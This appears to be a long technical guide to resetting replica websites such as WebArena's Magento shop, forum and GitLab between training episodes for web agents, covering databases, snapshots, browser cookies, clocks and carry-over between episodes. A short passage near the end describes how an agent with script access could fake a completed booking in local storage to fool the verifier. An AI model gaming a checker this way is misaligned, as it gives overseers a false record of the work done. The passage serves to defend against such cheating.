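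ServiceNow's *Environment Control*, part of the documentation for a revised benchmark called WebArena-Verified, describes two problems with running commands inside a container. The commands may change from one version of a site to the next, and some computing clusters don't allow them at all.

Each of ServiceNow's containers includes a small control program that accepts HTTP requests. A training program can send a request to `/reset` to restore the site, then check `/health` until the site is ready. The same calls work for the shop, the forum and GitLab, although each runs different software. The documentation lists Python methods for starting, stopping, restarting and waiting, but not for resetting, so a training program may have to send the reset request itself.

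The health check matters because a container can be running while the shop inside it is still loading. An agent that starts too early may see an error page and fail, which distorts training just as a CAPTCHA on a live website does.

ServiceNow also made the images smaller. According to its *Environments*, the shop's image shrank from 117 GB to 13.3 GB and GitLab's from 155 GB to 31.6 GB. Smaller images take less disk space and download faster, but they don't necessarily start faster. In an earlier version of the smaller images, the forum's container took two to three minutes to unpack its data when it first started.

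### Restoring only the database

Most of an agent's lasting changes are in the database, so a researcher can leave the container running and restore only the database. One way is to load a dump, which is a file containing the database's contents or the commands that recreate them. Similarly, the older WebArena-Verified images keep a compressed archive of the database inside each container, which the software unpacks to reset the site.

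Restoring the database isn't enough to reset the forum, because the database records which picture belongs to which post, but the pictures are separate files. An earlier version of ServiceNow's *Environments* lists two archives for the forum, one of about 1.6 GB for the database and another for the pictures, which take up about 6 GB. If an agent deleted a post and its picture, restoring only the database would bring back the post with a broken image. GitLab has the same problem on a larger scale, because its database describes each repository but the code is in ordinary files on disk.

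Replicas written by coding agents can be designed to avoid much of this. The sites in *WebHarbor* keep their changing data in a single SQLite file, so a reset can copy a saved seed file over the working one. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Microsoft's Mage team, 2026) extends these replicas to train a computer-use agent and restores a fresh working database from a read-only seed before every episode.

Keeping the data in one file also makes a reset easy to check. *WebHarbor* compares the working file with the seed byte by byte after a reset and again after the site has started. Each site has start-up code that fills an empty database. To pass this test, that code must stop immediately if it finds existing data, since even a write that changes no records can alter SQLite's internal bookkeeping.

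A database file identical to the seed copy shows that the database has been reset, but the running program could still hold old values in memory. *WebHarbor*'s instructions to coding agents require the site to read its records from the database and not from separate data files, so there are fewer places to check.

A third option is to cancel the changes with a transaction, a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. Programmers often open a transaction before a software test and cancel it afterwards, which undoes the changes almost instantly.

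Undoing an episode by rolling back a database transaction is hard with a complete shop. Magento opens and commits its own transactions as it handles requests, so an order may already be final when the confirmation page loads. The researcher would have to intercept those transactions and run the whole episode inside a larger one. Many databases also don't restore the counters that number new records after a rollback. If the cancelled order was number 1001, the next agent's order could be number 1002, and a verifier that expects 1001 would reject it.

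### Search indexes, caches and queued jobs

Large applications keep copies of their data outside the main database to make pages load faster. When an agent adds a kettle through the shop owner's site, for example, Magento writes it to the database and to a search index, which a separate program maintains. If the researcher restores only the database, the index still lists the kettle, so a search may count or link to a product the shop no longer has. A cache can cause similar errors by returning a page saved before the restore.

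Jobs queued before a reset can run after it. If an agent places order 1001, the application may add a confirmation email to a queue outside the database. When that job runs after the reset, order 1001 may no longer exist, or the next agent may have placed a new order with the same number.

Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Sandbox*, divide an application's state into three classes according to how a reset has to treat it:

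- Authoritative state, such as databases and files that users create, has no other source, so the reset has to restore it exactly.
- Derived state, such as caches and search indexes, comes from the authoritative state. The reset can either restore a saved copy or rebuild it, whichever is cheaper.
- Ephemeral state, such as a temporary connection between two programs, only has to exist while the site is running. The reset can create a new one.

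Rebuilding derived state, such as a search index, may take almost no time for a small site, but for a shop as large as WebArena's, restoring a saved index before each episode is probably faster than building a new one.

### Snapshots of files and memory

A file-system snapshot saves all the files in a storage area at one moment. It can include the database, uploaded files and search index, so the researcher doesn't need a separate method for each. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on saving and restoring agents' environments, gives typical times for two common tools, Btrfs and LVM. Saving a snapshot takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, and restoring one takes 10 milliseconds to one second.

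These times cover restoring the files but not restarting the programs that use them. A running database keeps recently used data in memory. If a researcher restores its files without stopping it, the database may keep returning a cart row that is no longer on disk, or write the old data back. The safe procedure is to stop the programs, restore the files and restart the programs. Starting a large application can take much longer than restoring its files.

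A virtual machine can avoid this start-up by saving the memory of its running programs. *DeltaBox* reports that Firecracker, a tool for running small virtual machines, takes 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds to save a snapshot and 120 to 700 milliseconds to restore one. But these snapshots include memory and not the file system. Restoring memory alone causes the opposite mismatch, because the files have changed since the memory was saved. The researcher therefore needs copies of the memory and the disk from the same moment.

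The table below shows which parts of the server each method restores, assuming that the whole site runs in one container or virtual machine and that the reset includes no extra steps such as clearing a cache or rebuilding an index.

| Method | Database | Uploaded files | Search index | Caches | Queued jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New container from the image | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Database dump, archive or SQLite copy | Yes | No | No | Only those in the database | Only those in the database |
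| Transaction rollback | Yes, except some counters | No | No | Only those in the database | Only those in the database |
| File-system snapshot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only those on disk | Only those on disk |
| Virtual-machine snapshot of memory and disk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these methods resets the browser, which may still hold a login cookie that the restored server doesn't recognise.

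### Copying whole files or changed blocks

Replacing a container restores every part of the server, so speeding up replacement would remove the need to track the parts separately. The main obstacle to faster replacement is how Docker typically stores changes.

Docker uses copy-on-write storage. All containers from one image share its files, and each container has a private layer for its own changes. The first time a program in a container opens a shared file for writing, the system copies the entire file into that container's private layer.

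Copying a file when it is opened for writing works well for small files such as settings. But a database may keep its tables in files of several gigabytes and open them for writing as soon as it starts, so the container copies them before an agent has loaded a page. Lu and colleagues measured about 6 GiB of writes for each launch of WebArena's shop.

Some file systems, including ZFS and Btrfs, apply copy-on-write to blocks, the small pieces into which they divide a file. When a program changes part of a file, the system writes new versions of the affected blocks and continues to share the rest. If F is the set of files that a container opens for writing, n is the number of blocks it changes and b is the size of a block, the amounts of copied data are roughly:

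$$C_{\text{file}} = \sum_{f \in F} \mathrm{size}(f) \qquad\qquad C_{\text{block}} = n \times b$$

A shop's database might be a 6 GiB file stored in 128 KiB blocks. If adding a kettle to the cart changes ten blocks, a block-level system writes 1.25 MiB, while a file-level system has to copy all 6 GiB. To reset the shop, the block-level system discards the changed blocks and goes back to the shared originals.

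Sharing blocks also speeds up reading, because the host machine can keep one copy of the blocks in memory and use it for all the shops that read them.

### WebServ's measurements

Lu and colleagues built a system called WebServ that runs each shop in Incus, an alternative to Docker, with ZFS for storage. Incus can run existing Docker images, so they didn't have to rewrite WebArena's sites. They compared the two systems on the WebArena shop:

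| Per shop | WebServ | Docker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch time | 1.78 s | 8.96 s | About 5 times faster |
| Storage | 28 MiB | 6.78 GiB | About 250 times less |
| Memory | 1.74 GiB | 1.63 GiB | About 7% more |

The storage result is the most convincing because it follows from how the two systems copy data. The launch times depend more on the test conditions. Lu and colleagues used a large server with 128 virtual processors and 1,024 GiB of memory. They launched ten containers one after another and timed only the last eight, when much of the data was probably already in memory. Elsewhere, they report that the shop takes about one minute to start in Docker, which may be closer to the time for a first launch from disk.

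Lu and colleagues also describe WebServ as having "sub-second startup", but the average they report is 1.78 seconds. The timed launches were sequential, so this average doesn't measure how long a launch takes when 200 containers start at once. They expect launch times to stay almost constant in that case because each launch writes so little data.

*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* copies this design for its own training, with Incus containers for the shop, the shop owner's site, GitLab and the forum. WebArena's map site stays in its original form. The team still found the setup fragile, which suggests, though from only one team's experience, that a fast launch doesn't guarantee a reliable one. Training on WebArena cost roughly twice as much as training on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, so the team left out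 some of the WebArena training runs it would have used for comparison.

### Why WebHarbor's resets appear slower

*WebHarbor* reports a mean reset time of 6.68 seconds and a median of 6 seconds, with 90% of resets finishing within 9 seconds. These figures don't show that a small SQLite site takes almost four times as long to reset as a full Magento shop takes to launch, which would be surprising.

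WebHarbor's times include data transfer and the overhead of Orchard, the separate system that manages its containers. Lu and colleagues timed container launches on one machine after a warm-up. The projects also measured different operations, since one restored an existing site and the other created a new one.

Launch times can also differ because researchers stop timing at different points. A container may start several seconds before the site can serve a page. For example, ServiceNow advises in its older documentation waiting about 30 seconds for the shop owner's site to finish initialising.

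In WebHarbor, starting a new site takes 7.43 seconds on average, only 0.75 seconds longer than resetting an existing one. Both operations probably spend most of their time on the same transfer and management work, so a faster way of copying files would probably save little. If copying the database took up most of the reset, reset times should vary greatly with the size of the site.

A fair comparison would run the same site on the same machine with both methods and measure the time from the reset request until the first correct page loads.

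### The cost of one training step

Suppose a training step uses 64 tasks with 8 rollouts each, and every rollout needs a clean shop. Each step then requires 64 × 8 = 512 resets. The table shows how long these would take if run one after another.

| Time per reset | Total for 512 resets |
|---|---|
| 1.78 s (WebServ's launch time) | 15 minutes |
| 8.96 s (Docker in the same test) | 76 minutes |
| 60 s (WebArena's upper estimate) | 8.5 hours |

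Researchers run many shops in parallel. With 200 shops, the 512 episodes fit into three rounds. If parallel launches didn't slow each other down, launching the shops for all three rounds would take about 27 seconds with Docker and about 5 seconds with WebServ.

But the containers share a disk. At 6 GiB per launch, Docker would write 3,072 GiB during the training step. This would take almost 26 minutes on a disk that writes 2 GiB per second, even if the launches ran in parallel. WebServ would write 14 GiB, which would take about 7 seconds. This is why Lu and colleagues identify disk speed, not memory, as the main limit on running more containers.

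The shops also take up disk space. With Docker, 200 simultaneous shops would need 200 × 6.78 GiB = 1,356 GiB. With WebServ, they would need 200 × 28 MiB, or about 5.5 GiB. Both figures exclude the image, which the containers share.

Whether these delays matter depends on the length of an episode. If an agent takes 20 steps of 3 seconds each, the episode lasts one minute. A reset of 1.78 seconds adds 3% to that time and one of 8.96 seconds adds 15%, while a one-minute reset doubles it. Researchers can hide part of the delay by preparing clean shops while other episodes are running, but the spare shops need memory and disk space. They can also skip the reset after a read-only task, provided the agent changed nothing.

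*WebHarbor*'s training run had 100 updates, each using 48 groups of 5 rollouts. That makes 24,000 episodes, not counting the groups that the software discarded because their rewards were all equal. At 6.68 seconds each, 24,000 resets would take about 45 hours in sequence, or about 11 minutes if split evenly across 240 parallel sites.

### Sharing the running programs

Block-level copying hardly changes how much memory a shop needs, because each container still runs its own web server, database and search program. At 1.74 GiB per shop, 200 shops need 348 GiB. Even 1,000 shops would need about 1,740 GiB, far more than Lu and colleagues' test machine had, although they write that their design can scale to thousands of rollouts on one host.

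Yan and colleagues reduce this overhead by letting many environments share the same running programs. Each environment has its own data, which they call a state capsule. When an agent clicks a button, the system attaches an environment number to the request, and the number determines which version of the database, cache and other data the programs use. Two agents can therefore use the same web server and see different shopping carts.

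A reset replaces the capsule while the programs continue to run:

1. The system stops accepting new actions for that environment and waits for unfinished requests and background jobs to end.
2. It prepares a clean capsule from the shared seed data.
3. It checks that every part of the new capsule is ready.
4. It switches the environment to the new capsule in a single operation, so that an agent never sees a new database with an old cache.

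The system rejects any delayed request from before the switch because it carries an old version number. If the reset fails, the environment keeps its previous capsule. This avoids a half-restored site, but the training program has to detect the failure, or the next agent will start with the last agent's changes.

In tests with eight environments running at once, this approach completed up to 6.2 times as many rollouts in a given time as Docker. It used up to 9.2 times less memory per environment and up to 504 times less additional storage. These are the largest improvements across benchmarks of both desktop software and websites, so WebArena's shopping site may gain less.

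Yan and colleagues also trained the same four-billion-parameter model with each system. Its success rate on WebArena rose from 8.25% to 13.05% with shared programs and to 12.93% with Docker. The similar results suggest that sharing didn't seriously disrupt training, though an occasional leak between environments wouldn't show up in them.

Such leaks are the main risk of this design. A separate container isolates an agent's changes even if the researcher doesn't know where the application stores them. When environments share programs, the researcher has to find every place the application can write data and direct each environment to its own copy. Yan and colleagues give an environment a private copy of any resource their system can't divide this way, which uses more memory and storage but doesn't require detailed knowledge of how the application works.

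## Why must cookies, browser storage and server data be restored together?

Resetting only the server can break the site for the next agent, even if the server returns exactly to its seed state. Cookies and browser storage hold values that refer to records on the server, and some of those records no longer exist after the reset.

A reset has to restore both sides of such a link, as with the forum's posts and pictures. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on saving and restoring agents' environments, applies the same rule to a file and its database entry. Websites have many of these links, most of which users never see.

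### When is a joint state consistent?

The joint state has five parts:

$$J = (D, S, B, P, t)$$

- D is the server's lasting data, such as the database and uploaded files.
- S is the server's login sessions, caches, search index and queued jobs.
- B is the browser's cookies, local storage, session storage and IndexedDB.
- P is the memory of the open page.
- t is the time on the clock.

Zhang and colleagues similarly describe their generated websites by the current page, the database, the session and the history of actions. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that modify websites, treats a cart page as a different state once it contains an item, even though the address stays the same, so a page's address alone would not be enough to identify the state.

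A reference is a value in one part of the joint state that works only if another part matches it. The WebArena shop has several:

- The session cookie in the browser needs a matching session record on the server.
- The browser's copy of the cart should match the cart in the database.
- A security token in an open form needs a matching token in the server's session.
- A cookie's expiry date has to be later than the current time.

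A joint state is consistent if every reference in it is valid:

$$\mathrm{valid}(r, J) = 1 \quad \text{for every reference } r \text{ in } J$$

The test depends on cookies, browser storage and server data together, because a cookie that matches a session record can still fail if it has expired.

A reset must remove the agent's changes and leave the browser and server data consistent with each other. At the end of an ordinary episode, the data is usually consistent, because the site updated both the browser and the server as the agent worked, but it contains the agent's changes. If each part is restored from a different moment, every part accurately copies an earlier state, but the references between them fail.

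An empty browser contains no references to the server, so it is consistent with any server state. A new browser session for each episode is therefore a safe default. *AMBER* (2026), which describes a method for training web agents, gives every rollout its own browser session and website container. But an agent in WebArena has to start signed in, and a login is a reference to the server.

### A phantom kettle in Magento's cart

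Each page header in the WebArena shop shows the browser's copy of the cart, not the database's, so Magento needs a way to check whether that copy is current.

The script that Magento runs in the browser does this by comparing version numbers. The copy in local storage has a number based on the time when the server produced it. A cookie named `section_data_ids` lists the number that the copy should have. When a page loads, the script requests a new copy from the server in any of these cases:

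- The cookie lists a copy that is missing from local storage.
- The two numbers differ.
- The copy has passed its 60-minute time limit.

Otherwise, the script displays the copy of the cart it already has. When the customer submits a form that changes the cart, the script deletes the local copy and adds 1,000 to the number in the cookie, so the next page loads the new cart from the server.

Both numbers are stored in the browser, so the script never compares its copy of the cart with the database. This works well enough in a real shop, where a customer's cart rarely changes unless the customer changes it. But a reset changes the cart in the database without updating the browser. The two numbers still match, so the script continues to display the old cart.

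Suppose a researcher signs in to the shop with an empty cart and saves the server and browser states. In the next episode, an agent orders a toaster and then adds a kettle to the cart. The table shows what a second agent would find if it started within the hour.

| What the researcher restores | Cart on the server | Copy in the browser | What the next agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | One kettle | One kettle | A leftover kettle in the cart and a leftover toaster order in the account |
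| Only the server | Empty | One kettle | A phantom kettle in the page header but an empty cart page, or a logged-out page if the server's snapshot is older than the login |
| Only the browser | One kettle | Empty | An empty cart in the page header, but a kettle on the cart page and a leftover toaster order in the account |
| Both sides | Empty | Empty | A clean start |

Because of these differences, an agent can act sensibly and still fail. Suppose the second agent has to finish with exactly one kettle in the cart, and the verifier reads the database. If the researcher restored only the server, the agent sees a kettle in the header, concludes that the task is done and gets a reward of 0 because the cart in the database is empty. If the researcher restored only the browser, the agent sees an empty cart, adds a kettle and fails because the database now has two.

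If neither the browser state nor the server data is restored, the agent can earn a reward of 1 without doing anything. The two still match, so a check that only compares the header with the database would not detect the problem.

The fault is hard to find because the phantom kettle disappears when the agent changes the cart, when the hour ends or when another part of the shop requests a new copy. An agent that adds a product early sees the correct cart for the rest of the episode, while another agent with the same starting state may never see it.

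Magento has two further safeguards. Its script deletes all the stored copies if the `mage-cache-sessid` cookie is missing or if an expiry time in local storage has passed. A researcher who clears the cookies but forgets local storage would therefore still get a correct cart. Neither safeguard helps if the researcher resets only the server and leaves the browser's cookies and local storage in place.

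Magento handles other private data this way too, and an earlier version of Adobe's documentation gives the customer's name as an example. If a reset removes the login session from the server but doesn't clear the browser's data, the header could still show a greeting with the customer's name while the server treats the agent as logged out.

Other applications have their own rules for stored copies. Discarding all of the browser's data after every episode is simpler than studying each application's rules, and it also works for applications whose rules nobody has checked.

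### Why a saved login can stop working

To get the login cookies that Zhou and colleagues load into the browser, the researcher starts the websites and then runs a script that logs in to each one and saves the cookies to files.

Login cookies can stop working after a reset because the website images were created before the login. If the researcher replaces the shop's container, the new one contains only the session records that were in the image. The browser then sends a session ID that the new server has no record of, so the shop treats the agent as a guest.

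The researcher can log in again after every reset, which takes time. The researcher can also take the server snapshot after signing in, so that it includes the login, and save the cookies at the same moment. This avoids repeated logins, but the saved session may eventually expire.

Restoring only the browser can cause the same failure. If an agent signs out during an episode, the server normally deletes or invalidates its session. Restoring the saved file then brings back a cookie for a session the server no longer accepts.

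Copying only the session cookie can also produce a misleading page. Suppose the task begins with a mug in the cart. Without a `section_data_ids` cookie or a local copy of the cart data, the Magento script has nothing to compare, so it does not request the cart. Unless another part of the page loads it, the header shows an empty cart even though the customer is signed in. Saving all the site's cookies avoids this, because the script then detects that the cart is listed in `section_data_ids` but has no local copy, and requests it.

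#### Security tokens in open pages

Browsers send login cookies automatically, so a malicious website could make a visitor's browser send the shop an order with the visitor's valid session cookie. This attack is called cross-site request forgery, or CSRF.

To prevent cross-site request forgery, a server puts an unpredictable token in each form and stores the token in the user's session. It accepts the form only if the browser returns the same token. A malicious website can trigger a request but cannot read the token.

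An open page keeps its token after a reset. If the server has since started a new session, the agent can click an "Add to Cart" button that looks functional and receive Magento's message "Invalid form key. Please refresh the page." A person would refresh the page and continue, but an agent in training might fail or learn to refresh pages before every important click. Reloading the page after the reset gives it a token from the current session.

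#### Logging in with a header

WebArena-Verified offers an alternative to saved cookies for the shop owner's site. ServiceNow added a module that reads a username and password from a special header (a line of extra information in an HTTP request). When the browser sends this header to the restored server, the module signs the user in, and the server creates a new session and returns the session's cookies.

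The server has just created the session, so it is valid no matter when the researcher made the image. The method also saves time by skipping the login form. ServiceNow's example adds the header to every request from that browser, which might sign an agent straight back in after it signs out. For a task that involves signing out, sending the header only during setup would be safer.

#### Tasks that start without a login

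Some agents have to practise logging in, for example on the working login pages of *WebHarbor*'s sites. A task that includes the login should start with the browser signed out, because a leftover cookie would let the agent skip the login.

*SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor websites over long periods, avoids the problem because its ten replicas are built for one client who is already signed in, so there is no login session to restore. But agents can't practise logging in, and one copy of a site is not designed to serve several users with separate accounts.

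*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, uses a cookie named `user_id` to choose which data a visitor sees. The site keeps the application's data and any uploaded files under that ID and can remove them together during a reset. The browser still needs the right ID, but the researcher only has to track that one ID.

### What Playwright saves

Researchers often control browsers with Playwright, a tool that lets a program open pages, click and type. Each episode can have its own browser context, an isolated session inside a shared browser. According to Playwright's *Authentication*, a program can save a context's storage state to a file and create later contexts from that file.

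Playwright's "storage state" file holds only part of a browser session, so its name can mislead. *Storage & Authentication*, which covers the command-line version of Playwright, calls cookies and local storage the "full browser state". Elsewhere, Playwright lists other parts of a session, including IndexedDB, the browser's cache, navigation history and open tabs.

| Part of the browser state | In the saved file? | What is missing if the task needs it |
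|---|---|---|
| Cookies | Yes | The login |
| Local storage | Yes | Preferences and copies of server data |
| Passkeys, which replace passwords | Yes | The ability to sign in with them |
| IndexedDB | Only if the researcher switches it on | Larger stored data and, on some sites, the login |
| Session storage | No | Data that belongs to one tab |
| Service workers and cached files | No | Pages that work without the server |
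| Half-filled forms and other page memory | No | Text and choices that the site has not saved |
| History and open tabs | No | Earlier pages and other tabs |

Firebase Authentication, a login service from Google, can store a site's login in IndexedDB. When it does, and the researcher hasn't turned on Playwright's IndexedDB setting, Playwright saves the file without the login and the agent starts signed out.

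Session storage can also hold a login. Tap, a company that makes browser software, explains in a blog post that some sites put short-lived access tokens there so that they disappear when the user closes the tab. Playwright has no built-in way to save session storage, so its documentation suggests copying the contents as text, then installing a script in the new context that writes them back before the page's own scripts run.

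This workaround can overwrite newer data, because Playwright runs such a script on every page load. Writing the same token to session storage again does no harm, but if the storage holds a traveller's chosen flight, the script would replace the agent's new choice with the old one. The script should therefore write the data only once.

A service worker is a script that a website installs in the browser, where it can answer requests without contacting the server. If an old service worker remains after a reset, it may show the agent a page from the previous episode. A new Playwright context does not contain the old service worker, and the site can install its service worker again when the agent visits.

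A new context also prevents the Back button from leading to pages from an earlier episode. WebArena's agents can use that button, so an old history could take them to another agent's order confirmation. A researcher who wants an episode to start on the third page of a purchase has to consider what the Back button should do, because opening that page directly would create a different history from clicking through the first two.

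Half-filled forms are harder to save because the text may exist only in the page's memory. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), a paper on training agents that use graphical interfaces, saves this memory with CRIU, a tool that records running programs so they can continue later. The saved copy includes the browser's memory and the variables of running scripts. Podman, an alternative to Docker, saves the container's changed files along with this copy.

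A restored browser can't continue its old network connections, so the system closes them and the browser opens new ones. The researchers check that the restored programs respond and that taking a screenshot works. They also compare the agent's observations and the verifier's scores before and after the restore. They acknowledge that these tests don't prove the two states are identical, and that later behaviour may differ if the site depends on outside services or events with unpredictable timing.

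When an episode starts on a shop's homepage, opening the page in a new context creates fresh page memory, and the login is usually the only browser data the episode needs.

### Cookies on different ports

Researchers often run several websites on one machine and give each a different port, a number the machine uses to route requests to the right program. In a typical WebArena installation, the shop might use `localhost:7770` and the forum `localhost:9999`.

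Browsers don't separate cookies by port. A cookie set by `localhost:7770` also goes to `localhost:9999`, and either site can replace the other's cookie if the name and path match. Browsers separate local storage more strictly, by origin, which is the combination of protocol, host name and port.

Magento and the forum program Postmill are both written in PHP, which names session cookies `PHPSESSID` by default. If both sites keep that name, signing in to the forum can replace the shop's session cookie. When the agent next opens the shop, the browser sends the forum's session ID. The shop has no record of that ID, so the agent appears to have signed out for no reason.

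Separate browser contexts would prevent the collision, but some tasks need several sites at once. About 6% of WebArena's tasks involve more than one site. A better solution is to give every site its own host name, such as `shop.test` and `forum.test`, even if all the names point to the same machine.

The two rules also affect saved browser states. Suppose a researcher saves the cookies and local storage for a shop at `localhost:7770` to a file, then loads the file into a browser that uses an identical shop at `localhost:7771`. The browser sends the cookies to the new shop, but the local storage remains attached to the old address. If the copies have different host names, the browser doesn't send the cookies either.

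A training system that runs 200 shops on 200 ports has to change the addresses in each saved file or create the browser data separately for each shop. It can avoid this by giving each episode an isolated network in which the server and browser always use the same name and port for the shop.

Playwright's workaround for session storage has a related weakness. The example script checks the host name but not the port, so it would write the same data into every site on `localhost`.

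### Expired cookies and tasks about "last month"

Even an exact copy of the browser and server state can stop working later, because the browser deletes expired cookies and the server may reject an old session even if its record still exists.

The simplest solution is to log in again after each reset. The researcher can also set the clock back to the time of the snapshot, but must do this for both the server and the browser, which may run on different machines.

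Suppose only the server's clock is set back to noon on 1 June 2023. The agent signs in, and the server sends a cookie that expires at 1 p.m. that day. The browser's clock reads December 2026, so the browser treats the cookie as having expired more than three years ago and discards it. The login fails even though the password was correct. A cookie that gives its lifetime as a number of seconds would avoid this problem.

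Magento's script would also request the cart again on every page if the server's clock were set to 2023 and the browser's to 2026. The script treats a copy of the cart as out of date 60 minutes after the server produced it, according to the browser's clock, so every copy would already be out of date when it arrived.

Clocks also affect what an instruction means. One WebArena example asks how much the customer spent on food in March 2023. The order history is part of the image, so the answer is the same every time the researcher restores that image. If the task instead asked about "last month", an agent run in April 2023 would look at March 2023, but one run in December 2026 would look at November 2026 and find no orders.

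A verifier with the original reference answer would reject this reasonable conclusion. If every agent in a GRPO group reached it, all the rewards would be 0 and the model would learn almost nothing from the group. If one agent instead guessed that "last month" meant the last month with any orders, training would reward a habit that gives wrong answers on a live website.

The question "When was the last time I bought shampoo?" is safer because the answer depends on the order history, not today's date. The answer still changes if an earlier agent's shampoo order remains after a reset, and the reference answer goes out of date if it is written as "two months ago" instead of as a date.

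Researchers can avoid most of these problems by writing exact dates into their tasks, but this makes the instructions less natural, since people do say "last month". Setting the clocks keeps the natural wording. Researchers could also move all the dates in the database forward at each reset, but they would have to update the reference answers too.

*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues) fixes the date selectors and time zones on its replicas. One of its tasks asks for a stay from 12 to 14 December without naming a year, and fixing the date means this always refers to the same stay. The time zone matters because an order placed at 11:30 p.m. on 31 March in New York falls on 1 April in London, which could change the customer's spending for March.

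For a complete application such as Magento, it's usually better to set the clock to a chosen starting time and let it run than to stop it. With a stopped clock, sessions would never expire and scheduled jobs might never start.

### Replicas that keep all their data in the browser

A replica can avoid many mismatches by keeping its changing data in one place. REAL keeps this data in the browser's local storage, and the server only supplies the pages and scripts. An agent that books a stay or sends an email changes data only in its own browser, so agents with separate browsers don't see each other's changes, even though Garg and colleagues host the sites publicly.

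The joint state of such a replica is the browser storage, the page's memory and the clock. The agent is already signed in, so there is no server session to match. The researcher resets a site by opening its `/clear` page, which deletes the local session, or by starting a new browser context.

*OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of tasks across desktop, mobile and web applications, has nine browser-based applications with a similar design. Before the agent takes control in each task, a setup program resets the application's data to the seed, adds records such as earlier orders or saved notes, opens the application and checks the starting state.

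Timing problems can occur even when everything is kept in the browser, because Chrome may hold recent changes in memory before writing them to disk. *OS-Omni* reads the saved files to score an episode, so it first makes Chrome write the changes. Otherwise, the verifier could miss an agent's last action.

The design also makes scoring convenient. For tasks that change a site, Garg and colleagues compare the local storage before and after the episode and require exact matches with the expected values. However, *WAREX* (2025), which tests how agents cope with unreliable websites, used REAL's language-model judge for all 112 tasks because its researchers considered the judge more accurate than the local-storage check.

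Agents could also cheat. REAL can give them low-level control of the browser, including the ability to run their own scripts. An agent with that access could write a completed booking into local storage without visiting the checkout, and the verifier would find the expected data. Researchers can prevent this by limiting agents to clicks and typing.

Replicas without a server can't reproduce some ordinary features of a website. For example, a seller using another browser would never see the buyer's order, and an agent can't learn what to do when a server ends its session. These replicas are easier to reset, which makes up for their limits on tasks with one user and one browser. Tasks that involve several users, or a login that can fail, need a server.

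### The order of a joint reset

When the browser and server both hold data, the order of the reset steps matters. Signing in before the server reset creates a session that the reset then deletes. Leaving the old page open is also risky, because its scripts can send requests during the reset.

For a replica such as the WebArena shop, a safe order is:

1. Run the verifier on the finished episode, including any data it needs from the browser.
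2. Close the browser context. This removes its cookies, stored data, page memory and history, and stops the old page from sending more requests.
3. Stop new requests to the server, and wait for unfinished requests and background jobs to end.
4. Set the server's clock if the task depends on a particular date.
5. Restore the database, files, search index, caches and sessions to the same moment. Clear or rebuild anything that the snapshot does not include.
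6. Start any programs that the reset stopped, and wait until the site passes its health check.
7. Create a new browser context with the same date and time zone as the server.
8. Sign in to the restored server, or load cookies whose session is part of the snapshot. Add any other browser data that the task requires.
9. Open the starting page and compare what it shows with the database.
10. Give the agent control.

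The wait in step 3 is easy to leave out, because a reset often appears to work without it. When Yan and colleagues had their system switch to the new state immediately, old and new data mixed in all 100 trials. The data did not mix in any trial when the system first waited for unfinished requests. The researchers designed the test to provoke the fault, so it would occur less often in ordinary training, but a training run with tens of thousands of resets gives it many chances to occur.

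Restoring more than the database adds little time. On one WebArena task, Yan and colleagues measured a reset of 1.91 seconds without the other server data and 3.00 seconds with it, a small difference compared with an episode that lasts a minute. The task only read data, so the measurement doesn't show how many errors the fuller reset prevents.

Signing in can change the server's data, for example by recording the time of the customer's last visit. Any byte-by-byte comparison of the database with the seed should therefore happen before step 8. The comparison in step 9 can be narrower. For the kettle task, it would check that the page shows the right customer, the cart is empty in both the header and the database, and the account has no order from an earlier episode.

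If the check fails, the training software should repeat the reset before it starts the episode.

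## What happens when one episode's changes reach another?

Carry-over occurs when a change made in one episode is visible in another. It happens when an episode starts on a server that still holds an earlier agent's changes. A complete reset between episodes prevents this. Carry-over also happens when several agents use one server at the same time. These agents need separate data while they work, because their episodes overlap and the server can't be reset between them.

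### Leftovers from earlier tasks

According to WebArena's instructions, as copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, researchers should reset the sites after all 812 tasks, so the last task starts with any changes left by the previous 811 episodes.

Most leftover changes are harmless, but some tasks depend on records that other tasks change. In one forum task, the agent must find the user who made the latest post in the Worcester section and count how many of that user's comments have more downvotes than upvotes. On the original site, the answer is 1. If an earlier agent posted in that section, the latest post belongs to the agent's own account, and the right answer may be different, but the verifier would still accept only 1.

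A change left over from an earlier episode can also reverse what a click does. *AMBER* shows an agent that has to like all three of a user's posts in one forum section. After the agent upvotes a post, its button changes to "Retract upvote". Suppose eight agents attempt this task one after another without a reset, and each clicks the three buttons without reading the labels. The first agent adds the votes and passes, the second removes them and fails, the third adds them again, and so on. GRPO would give the same clicks an advantage of +1 in four rollouts and −1 in the other four.

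Earlier episodes can even stop later ones from acting. WebArena's forum limits how often a user can post, and all the agents post from one account. The copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms includes a workaround in which the researcher marks the user as trusted in the forum's database, which allows 15 messages every five minutes. That can still be too few for training. If a task requires two posts and eight agents attempt it within five minutes, they need 16 messages, so the forum rejects the last one and that agent fails because of the other agents' posts.

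A full server reset removes the earlier posts and any record of how many there were. It also removes the trusted setting, unless the researcher has saved it in the image.

### How quickly small risks add up

Suppose each earlier task has a 0.1% chance of altering a record that the last task needs, and that these chances are independent. The probability that the last of 812 tasks starts clean is:

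$$P(\text{clean start}) = (1 - 0.001)^{811} \approx 0.44$$

Averaged over all 812 tasks, the chance of a clean start is about 68%. The 0.1% is assumed for illustration, and the real risk varies by task. Other episodes are very unlikely to affect a question about driving times, but any agent that posts in a section can affect a task about the newest post there.

More frequent resets help a great deal. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026), a study of agents that adapt while they are being tested, runs 108 WebArena tasks in each of three rounds and restores the sites between rounds. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, used a subset of 165 tasks, and reset the containers and recreated the logins before evaluation. With the same assumed risk, and no other resets during a run, the last task would fare as follows:

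| Tasks between resets | Chance that the last task starts clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 108 | 90% |
| 165 | 85% |
| 812 | 44% |

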